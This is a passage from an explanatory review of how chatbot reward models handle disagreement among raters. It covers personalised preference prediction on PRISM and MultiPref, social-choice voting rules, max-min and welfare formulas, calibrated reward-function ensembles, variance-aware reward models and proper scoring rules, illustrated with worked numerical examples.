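Few datasets allow the same comparison for chatbot answers. The main one is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues used as the starting point for their later experiment. It contains 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave, and then talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. They rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

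PRISM has many participants and a lot of information about each, but they wrote their own prompts, so they didn't rate the same answers. The random-rater ceiling is therefore unknown, because nobody can calculate how often two participants would agree. *PEARL* (2026) reports that participants' average ratings of any given LLM had a standard deviation of more than 13 points out of 100. That spread could arise because participants rated different outputs and because some people give higher marks to everything, so it doesn't confirm the paper's claim that people judge the same output very differently.

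Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a test from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. With a 70-billion-parameter LLM as the judge, they got these results:

| Information about the user | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Demographics | 53.9% | n/a |
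| A persona that an LLM inferred from past choices | 53.8% | 53.7% |
| Selected past choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The margins of error are about 1.2 points for PRISM and 4 points for Chatbot Arena. Past choices again gave the highest score, but with this judge the written description did not help by itself. The order changes with smaller LLMs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the persona gave the highest score on Chatbot Arena, at 57.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, past choices made no clear difference on either dataset, while demographics added 3.3 points on PRISM. Three existing kinds of personalised reward model scored between 54% and 58% on PRISM. The judge in the top row saw no examples, so some of the gain from past choices may have come from seeing human choices in general, as in He and colleagues' control.

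These accuracies are low partly because Ryan and colleagues, looking for questions of taste, kept only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly. An LLM judge will score close to 50% on such pairs, and the user may have had no firm view on some of them either. The 54.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how predictable PRISM ratings are.

With so few labels per person, training a separate model for each user barely works, if at all. *EXACT* (2026) tested this as a baseline on ten PRISM participants with about 20 pairs each. Accuracy was 54.8%, 58.9% or 49.6%, depending on the starting LLM. The participants and their labels were the same each time, so inconsistent raters can't explain the gap between 49.6% and 58.9%. On a second dataset, the LLM that did worst on PRISM did best. According to *Drift* (2025), no PRISM user supplies more than 50 instances, too few to build a reliable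 reward model of one person.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports larger gains using PRISM, but its results reflect GPT-4o's simulation of the participants rather than their own choices. It took the participants' descriptions from the dataset and had GPT-4o play the participants and make the choices. It also had another LLM rewrite answers to suit particular users, so that the pairs would contrast.

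Kirk and colleagues ran the most direct test with real raters. They trained one chatbot on everyone's PRISM ratings together and another that also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They preferred both chatbots to an untuned one and to one that had a description of the user in its instructions. The individually tuned chatbot did only marginally better than the shared one.

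The margin might be small even if people's tastes differ a lot. Some tastes will have changed in two years. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues point out that a shared model can learn which sort of answer suits which sort of prompt. A prompt about scripture, for example, already gives the model some information about the person who wrote it. Kirk and colleagues also limited the original answers to 50 words to stop length from dominating the ratings. Zhang and colleagues identified length as one of the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so PRISM's word limit may have removed one of the easiest preferences to learn.

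### A real limit or immature methods

Compared side by side, the gains don't depend in any simple way on how much data each person supplied.

| Study | Information used | Labels per person | Gain over the comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Past judgments | 8 | About 4 points over another person's judgments |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | Past choices | Usually 5 to 15 pairs | 3.4 points over no information, with the largest LLM |
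| Orlikowski and colleagues | ID number | About 29 to 244 in training | Large on all five tasks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Learned numbers for each user | About 46 ratings | Marginal over a shared model |

Information about the rater has raised the apparent ceiling only slightly for chatbot answers. With eight examples, it eliminated about 8% of the errors on both tasks in He and colleagues' experiment, and Ryan and colleagues' gain on PRISM was nearly the same proportion. Gains are larger for judgments of offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities, where people may differ mainly in how readily they apply a label.

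At least some disagreement about chatbot answers is surely inconsistency, which no amount of personal information could predict. In the small retest of chatbot comparisons described earlier, ten people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. By the same reasoning that applies to pairwise agreement, the best possible accuracy for a scorer with complete knowledge of those people was somewhere between 68% and 80%.

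Personalised scorers on PRISM are still only about 58% accurate. If that were the limit, people would repeat their own choices on those pairs at most 58% of the time. This is possible, since participants in the retest repeated their choices 58.6% of the time when they had called one response only slightly better. But Ryan and colleagues had already dropped the pairs with the closest ratings, so the true limit is probably higher. The missing neutral labels, the nine-point swing between base models and the benefit from spoken explanations also suggest that immature methods and short records are the larger part of the problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify this without a delayed retest of their annotators.

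MultiPref would be a better dataset for this than PRISM. Several people judged each pair, which gives at least a range for the random-rater ceiling, and each rater has a far longer record than any PRISM user. A scorer could learn from 150 of a person's choices and predict the rest, with another rater's 150 choices as the control. If it still gained only three or four points, and a retest showed that the raters were consistent, the scorer itself would be the next possible cause to examine.

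## Choosing whose preferences a model should learn

A developer can raise a scorer's maximum accuracy by changing what it predicts, but a target that is easier to predict isn't necessarily better to train on. For example, a scorer could perfectly predict preferences that always favor the shorter answer, but a chatbot trained on those preferences would be useless to most people.

Suppose 60% of a large group of raters consistently prefer answer A, and the other 40% consistently prefer answer B. A scorer can predict the majority label every time, but a chatbot that follows it will always give the 40% the answer they like less. Even if the scorer learns the exact 60–40 split, a chatbot that gives one answer still has to choose between A and B.

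| How the chatbot chooses | A's supporters get their favourite | B's supporters get their favourite | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Gives A 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each user their own favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying the population's split pleases fewer people than always giving A, because the chatbot often gives A to someone who wants B, or B to someone who wants A. But it sometimes gives B's supporters what they want, and the coin toss does the most for the worse-off side. Measuring how well a model predicts preferences can't settle which of these approaches is fairest. The approach in the last row is ideal only if the chatbot knows what each user prefers and the user's preference should decide the matter.

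### Three ways to respond to disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model adapts its answer to a chosen perspective, such as a culture or an ethical theory. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism too. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a specified population would.

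With Overton pluralism, a model often doesn't have to choose between preferences. A chatbot asked about the necklace could make the case for both gold and silver. But this makes the answer longer, which goes against the preference of anyone who wanted a short one, and a chatbot can't both comply with a request and refuse it. Somebody must also decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or with support from a large part of the population. They warn that setting the range of reasonable answers badly creates false balance, and they suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

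Distributional pluralism suits researchers who use a model to pilot a survey or simulate a population. Ordinary preference training seems to reduce it. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's, before and after such training. For Gemma 7B, the distance from US answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. The distance also rose in almost every other comparison, although all the models were small or are now old.

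Copying a population's mix of opinions is harder to defend for a chatbot that gives advice. If 10% of people hold a harmful opinion, the chatbot will express it one time in ten. Developers could first remove unreasonable answers, but they would still need to choose the population. For most open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

### The same votes can elect different answers

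The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments should define success as separate questions. Social choice theory offers tools for both. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers already combine people's preferences when they train a reward model on pooled labels, and should openly choose the rule for doing so.

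They give an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each answer wins under one of three voting rules. Under the Borda count, which a Bradley–Terry reward model implicitly follows, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first-place votes and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, which ranked pairs breaks by dropping the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

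Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. People usually respond by relaxing that condition. Under the Borda count, for example, the group's ranking of A and B can change when people move a third option in their rankings.

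In the earlier example where 60% of raters loved A, a Bradley–Terry model ranked A first without C but ranked B first when C was included. C could have been a slightly worse rewording of B, so adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make the original win. Conitzer and colleagues point out that near-copies are rare among restaurants but may be quite common among chatbot answers.

The rule for combining ratings also affects whether raters have a reason to be honest. If three raters privately value an answer at 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, so that rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

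Conitzer and colleagues suggest two points at which developers could apply an explicit rule for combining preferences. Developers could have a jury rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings and train on the result. Alternatively, they could train a model to predict individual raters from their characteristics, simulate a representative sample of the people affected, and combine the simulated ratings. The second approach requires predicting individuals from descriptions, which the persona experiments suggest LLMs do poorly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a later survey, describes conditions under which current alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of such rules.

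### The case for the majority and the average

When a chatbot must give everyone the same answer, the majority's choice disappoints the fewest people. The average value to users, if it can be measured, also accounts for how much each person cares. Training on either target gives everyone the same model, which makes auditing easier. Conitzer and colleagues note that when a question has a correct answer, consulting many different people reduces the chance of missing something important.

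These arguments depend on the raters resembling the users. In the earlier example, 90% of programmers and 30% of beginners prefer A. If 80% of the raters are programmers, 78% of the labels favour A. If 80% of the users are beginners, 58% of users prefer B. A scorer could reach its ceiling of 78% on this pair and still lead the chatbot to give most users the answer they like less. More labels from the same raters would make that mistake more likely. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, says that current datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people. Conitzer and colleagues propose borrowing the methods that organisers use to select representative citizens' assemblies.

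Better sampling doesn't help a minority that the majority harms or neglects, like the students who need Pell Grants in the college-admissions example. Following the majority on several matters can also leave most people dissatisfied with at least one. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and tone. A chatbot that follows the majority each time suits only 21.6% of people on all three and suits 6.4% on none. Any other single combination would fully suit even fewer people. If the chatbot follows the average preference instead, a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh many with mild ones.

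### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers don't have to choose between ignoring a minority and ignoring everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for combining the values u that n people place on an answer:

welfare = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

α sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people who are worse off. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, at α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest value anyone receives. In the next example, each setting picks a different answer.

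| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **6.4** | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.8 | **5.6** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

The max-min rule, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, chooses the answer with the highest minimum score. Its appeal is that nobody has to accept a very bad result so that others can have a slightly better one. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies the rule to chatbot training by maximising the reward of the worst-off group. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) list it among methods that train a separate reward model for each group, and note that such methods depend on how developers define the groups and can run short of data.

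The main objection is that the rule can take more from the larger group than it gives to the smaller one. In moving from B to C, each person in the larger group loses two points and each person in the smaller group gains one. The rule would make the same move if the smaller group were 1% of users. The rule also requires ratings that are comparable across groups. A group that gives low marks to everything will look worst off on every request, and the chatbot will end up following that group alone. Small groups add a statistical problem, because the group with the lowest estimated reward is often one whose reward the developers have underestimated. Finally, a group that wants harmful answers would gain a veto unless developers first exclude those answers.

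Developers may not want to commit to one value of α. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe building a small portfolio of chatbot policies, so that at least one is close to the best possible for each of a wide range of such rules. Someone still has to choose a rule, but they can first compare how the policies behave.

### Serving each user separately

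Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences rather than seek a fair compromise. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single chatbot must fail one of these groups, whereas a personalised one can satisfy both. She calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning minorities gain and nobody loses.

Personalisation helps the minority without hurting the majority only if the model is good at telling users apart. Suppose 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, and the model identifies each user's preference correctly 75% of the time. Compared with always giving the majority's answer, the minority's satisfaction rises from 0% to 75%, but the majority's falls from 100% to 75%. Average satisfaction still rises from 60% to 75%, so the trade may be worth making. Below 60% accuracy, always giving the majority's answer pleases more people. Gârbacea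 cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text tasks, but the gains in predicting choices between chatbot answers were only a few points.

She also answers several objections, including that personalisation removes the shared standards that let regulators hold a company to account. She proposes "bounded personalisation", in which tone, format and level of detail can vary freely. Value-laden subjects need safeguards such as transparency and user control, and factual accuracy and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but someone still has to set the boundaries for everyone, so a smaller collective choice remains. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes public deliberation and a way to contest the rules.

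Another objection is manipulation. A model with information about a person's values and weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to sway them, and could slowly shift their preferences to suit the company that runs it. Gârbacea's weakest reply is that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation. A uniform chatbot may push people towards the same opinions, but it doesn't exploit information about each of them.

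Personalisation could also create echo chambers if a model learns which views a user likes and repeats them. Gârbacea proposes requiring some diversity of viewpoints, and notes that many people would rather avoid filter bubbles. She adds that shared models carry the opposite risk, citing a 2026 study in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70% after heavy use of LLMs. The privacy risk is harder to avoid, because the past choices that improve predictions can also reveal a person's politics or health. Letting users see and delete their profiles would help, as would sorting users into a few broad groups instead of profiling each person.

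### When preferences are a poor guide

All these targets rely on raters' choices to show what they value, but those choices are sometimes a poor guide. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people favour assertive answers. If every rater prefers a confident false answer to a hedged true one, the ceiling on predicting their labels is 100%, but training on those labels still makes the chatbot worse.

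People may also have no settled view to report. Conitzer and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their answers had moral consequences. Developers could try to correct such labels, but Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a "true" value always exists, and worry that a company could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Factual claims are easier to handle because developers can check them instead of polling raters.

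### Reward functions that vote like the population

Halpern and colleagues' own method preserves a population's split without any information about who the raters are. It learns several reward functions and gives each a weight. The predicted share for answer A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B. A set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (predicted share − true share)² ≤ ε

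where the average covers all requests and pairs of answers. Three functions are enough to match the three pairs from earlier sections exactly.

| Reward function | Weight | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | A | A | B |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | B | A |
| 3 | 0.1 | B | B | B |
| Total weight for A | | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A set like this can also reproduce the three-group cycle, with one function for each group, which no single reward model can do.

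The functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. In the table, nobody who prefers A in the second pair also prefers A in the third. A different set of functions, with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, gives the same three shares even though everyone who prefers A in the second pair also prefers it in the third. As Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, which set is right can't be determined from the shares. The shares also aren't enough to establish whether disagreement is stable.

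Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. A simple version of the argument starts by picking k raters at random and giving each a function that matches their preferences. If a share p of the population prefers A, the squared error in the sample's share averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must have an error no larger than the average, so some set of 25 functions has an error of 0.01 or less, or a typical miss of ten percentage points. The proof shows that a good set exists but not how to find it from labels. Even with one request and exact shares, finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

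In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust the weights after adding each model. They built sets of up to eight models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models had lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve if its full vote always went to the answer it scored higher.

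That is an easy test. On any pair, the squared error of the best such function minus that of always predicting 50% equals 0.75 minus the majority's share of the votes. Always predicting 50% therefore does better overall when the average majority share is below 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so always predicting 50% should also beat the single function on those two datasets. The results on the other two datasets, where the averages are 76% and 84%, are more informative. A harder test would be a comparison with the probabilities from one Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares.

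Developers can train a separate chatbot on each function in a set of reward functions, which they can't do with one model's probabilities. They can then show users several chatbots' answers, let each user pick a chatbot, or choose one at random according to the weights. These options roughly match Sorensen and colleagues' three forms of pluralism, so developers using this method can still choose among them.

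Some functions might represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers, functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with a limited loss of calibration. This limit is loose when the population is divided. In the three-pair example, even the best function disagrees with a random rater 26.7% of the time, and the theorem allows a typical error of at least 36 percentage points after removal. The actual loss could be much smaller.

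A model that correctly predicts how a group splits on every pair of answers can also be wrong about how many people favour each of three answers. If half the group ranks the answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, the group splits evenly on every pair and B is nobody's favourite. If the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B instead, the group still splits evenly on every pair, but B is the favourite of half the group. Developers would need to collect full rankings to tell these groups apart.

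### Predicting a mean and a spread

Another approach, like Zhang and colleagues' distributional model, keeps one reward model but has it predict a mean r and a spread s for each answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, the formula gives 76%. Doubling all four numbers also gives 76%, and so does adding the same constant to both means. Choices between answers therefore can't fix the scale of the rewards or their spreads. Rescaling by itself doesn't change which answers look best or most divisive. The larger practical difficulty is probably that most requests have only one or two comparisons, which is little evidence for separating a wide gap with a large spread from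 a narrow gap with a small one.

Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed thresholds on the value of a single answer. We can call them "acceptable", at 0, and "good", at 1. If 84% of people would rate an answer above "acceptable" and 50% above "good", the mean must be 1 and the spread about 1. If only 69% would rate it above "acceptable" and the same 50% above "good", the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 2. Two thresholds are needed because the mean and spread are both unknown and each threshold gives only one equation.

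In simulations with known true values, the anchored model recovered both means and spreads better than the same model without anchors. Fang and colleagues had no human anchor labels for real answers, so they used scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek LLM judges. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of the scores fell below the lower one and a quarter above the upper one. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

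| Reward model | MultiPref, 1B | MultiPref, 8B | HelpSteer2, 1B | HelpSteer2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 44.7% | 72.6% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 58.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 48.1% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 88.2% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 67.0% | 82.9% | 74.9% | 88.0% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek Pro | 55.6% | 80.7% | 73.5% | 88.8% |
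| Anchors from DeepSeek Flash | 58.6% | 83.1% | 72.7% | 87.6% |

On MultiPref, anchors raised the accuracy of both the 1B and 8B mean-and-spread models by 2 to 19 points. On HelpSteer2, they raised the 1B model's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, which brought it roughly level with the Bradley–Terry models, but made almost no difference to the 8B model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored 8B models trained on MultiPref scored between 60.5% and 61.3%, compared with 60.9% without anchors.

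The MultiPref gains may come from the extra information about quality in the anchor labels rather than from a better estimate of the spread. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table. Copying the anchor model can't fully explain the gains, because the 8B model with DeepSeek Flash anchors scored slightly higher than Flash's own 81.7%. Giving an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same anchor labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

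The learned spread may not measure human disagreement either. The theory assumes that the anchor labels reflect the same range of opinion as the preferences, but one model scored each real answer once. RewardBench can't test the spread because each of its items has a single correct answer.

Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 chatbot answers. Selection worked better when they ranked answers by a low percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. At the 25th percentile, for example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a spread of 2 scores 0.65, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 scores 1.16. Ranking this way favours answers that few people would dislike, which is a milder form of protecting the worst-off. But another reward model scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people in the minority were happier with them.

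### How to score each target

A scorer that predicts a distribution needs a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true share. The squared penalty and the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models are both proper, but accuracy is not, as three predictions for the 60–40 pair show.

| Predicted share for A | Accuracy | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
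|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |

All three predictions pick A, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. The average absolute difference from individual labels is an even worse measure, because it is lowest for a prediction of 100%. Halpern and colleagues don't report accuracy because their method predicts vote shares rather than majorities.

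Ordinary calibration, which checks whether A wins 60% of the time when a scorer predicts 60%, isn't enough either. A scorer that predicts 60% for all three example pairs passes that check without distinguishing between them. The squared penalty reveals this flaw, because the scorer's penalty is 0.24 and a perfect scorer's would be 0.18.

If developers compare predictions with vote shares instead of individual labels, a small panel adds squared error that no scorer can avoid. With n raters per pair, the expected added error for a pair is p(1 − p)/n, which averages 0.045 across the three example pairs with four raters. Developers can estimate it from the votes by dividing each pair's observed p(1 − p) by n − 1, then subtract the average of these estimates from the measured error.

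The other targets need different tests.

| Target | Score | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Panel majority | Accuracy on the majority label | The ceiling for that number of raters |
| Panel mean | R² against the mean mark | The Spearman–Brown ceiling |
| Worst-off group | Method error for each group separately | The other groups' method error |
| Individual user | Accuracy on that person's new labels | How often the person repeats a label, and a scorer given someone else's labels |
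| All reasonable answers | Share of reasonable answers included, and share of included answers that are reasonable | A list that people have checked |

Accuracy alone can mislead a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group. Beginners disagree with each other more than programmers do, so even a perfect scorer would match a smaller share of beginners' labels. Lower accuracy for beginners therefore doesn't mean the scorer treats them worse.

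Developers should also test the chatbot's choices separately from the scorer's predictions. If 60% of people prefer A, a scorer that predicts 60% gets the best possible score on the distribution, but a chatbot that uses it to give A every time still gives 40% of people the answer they didn't want. Developers could measure that loss by asking users in each group to rate the answers they received.
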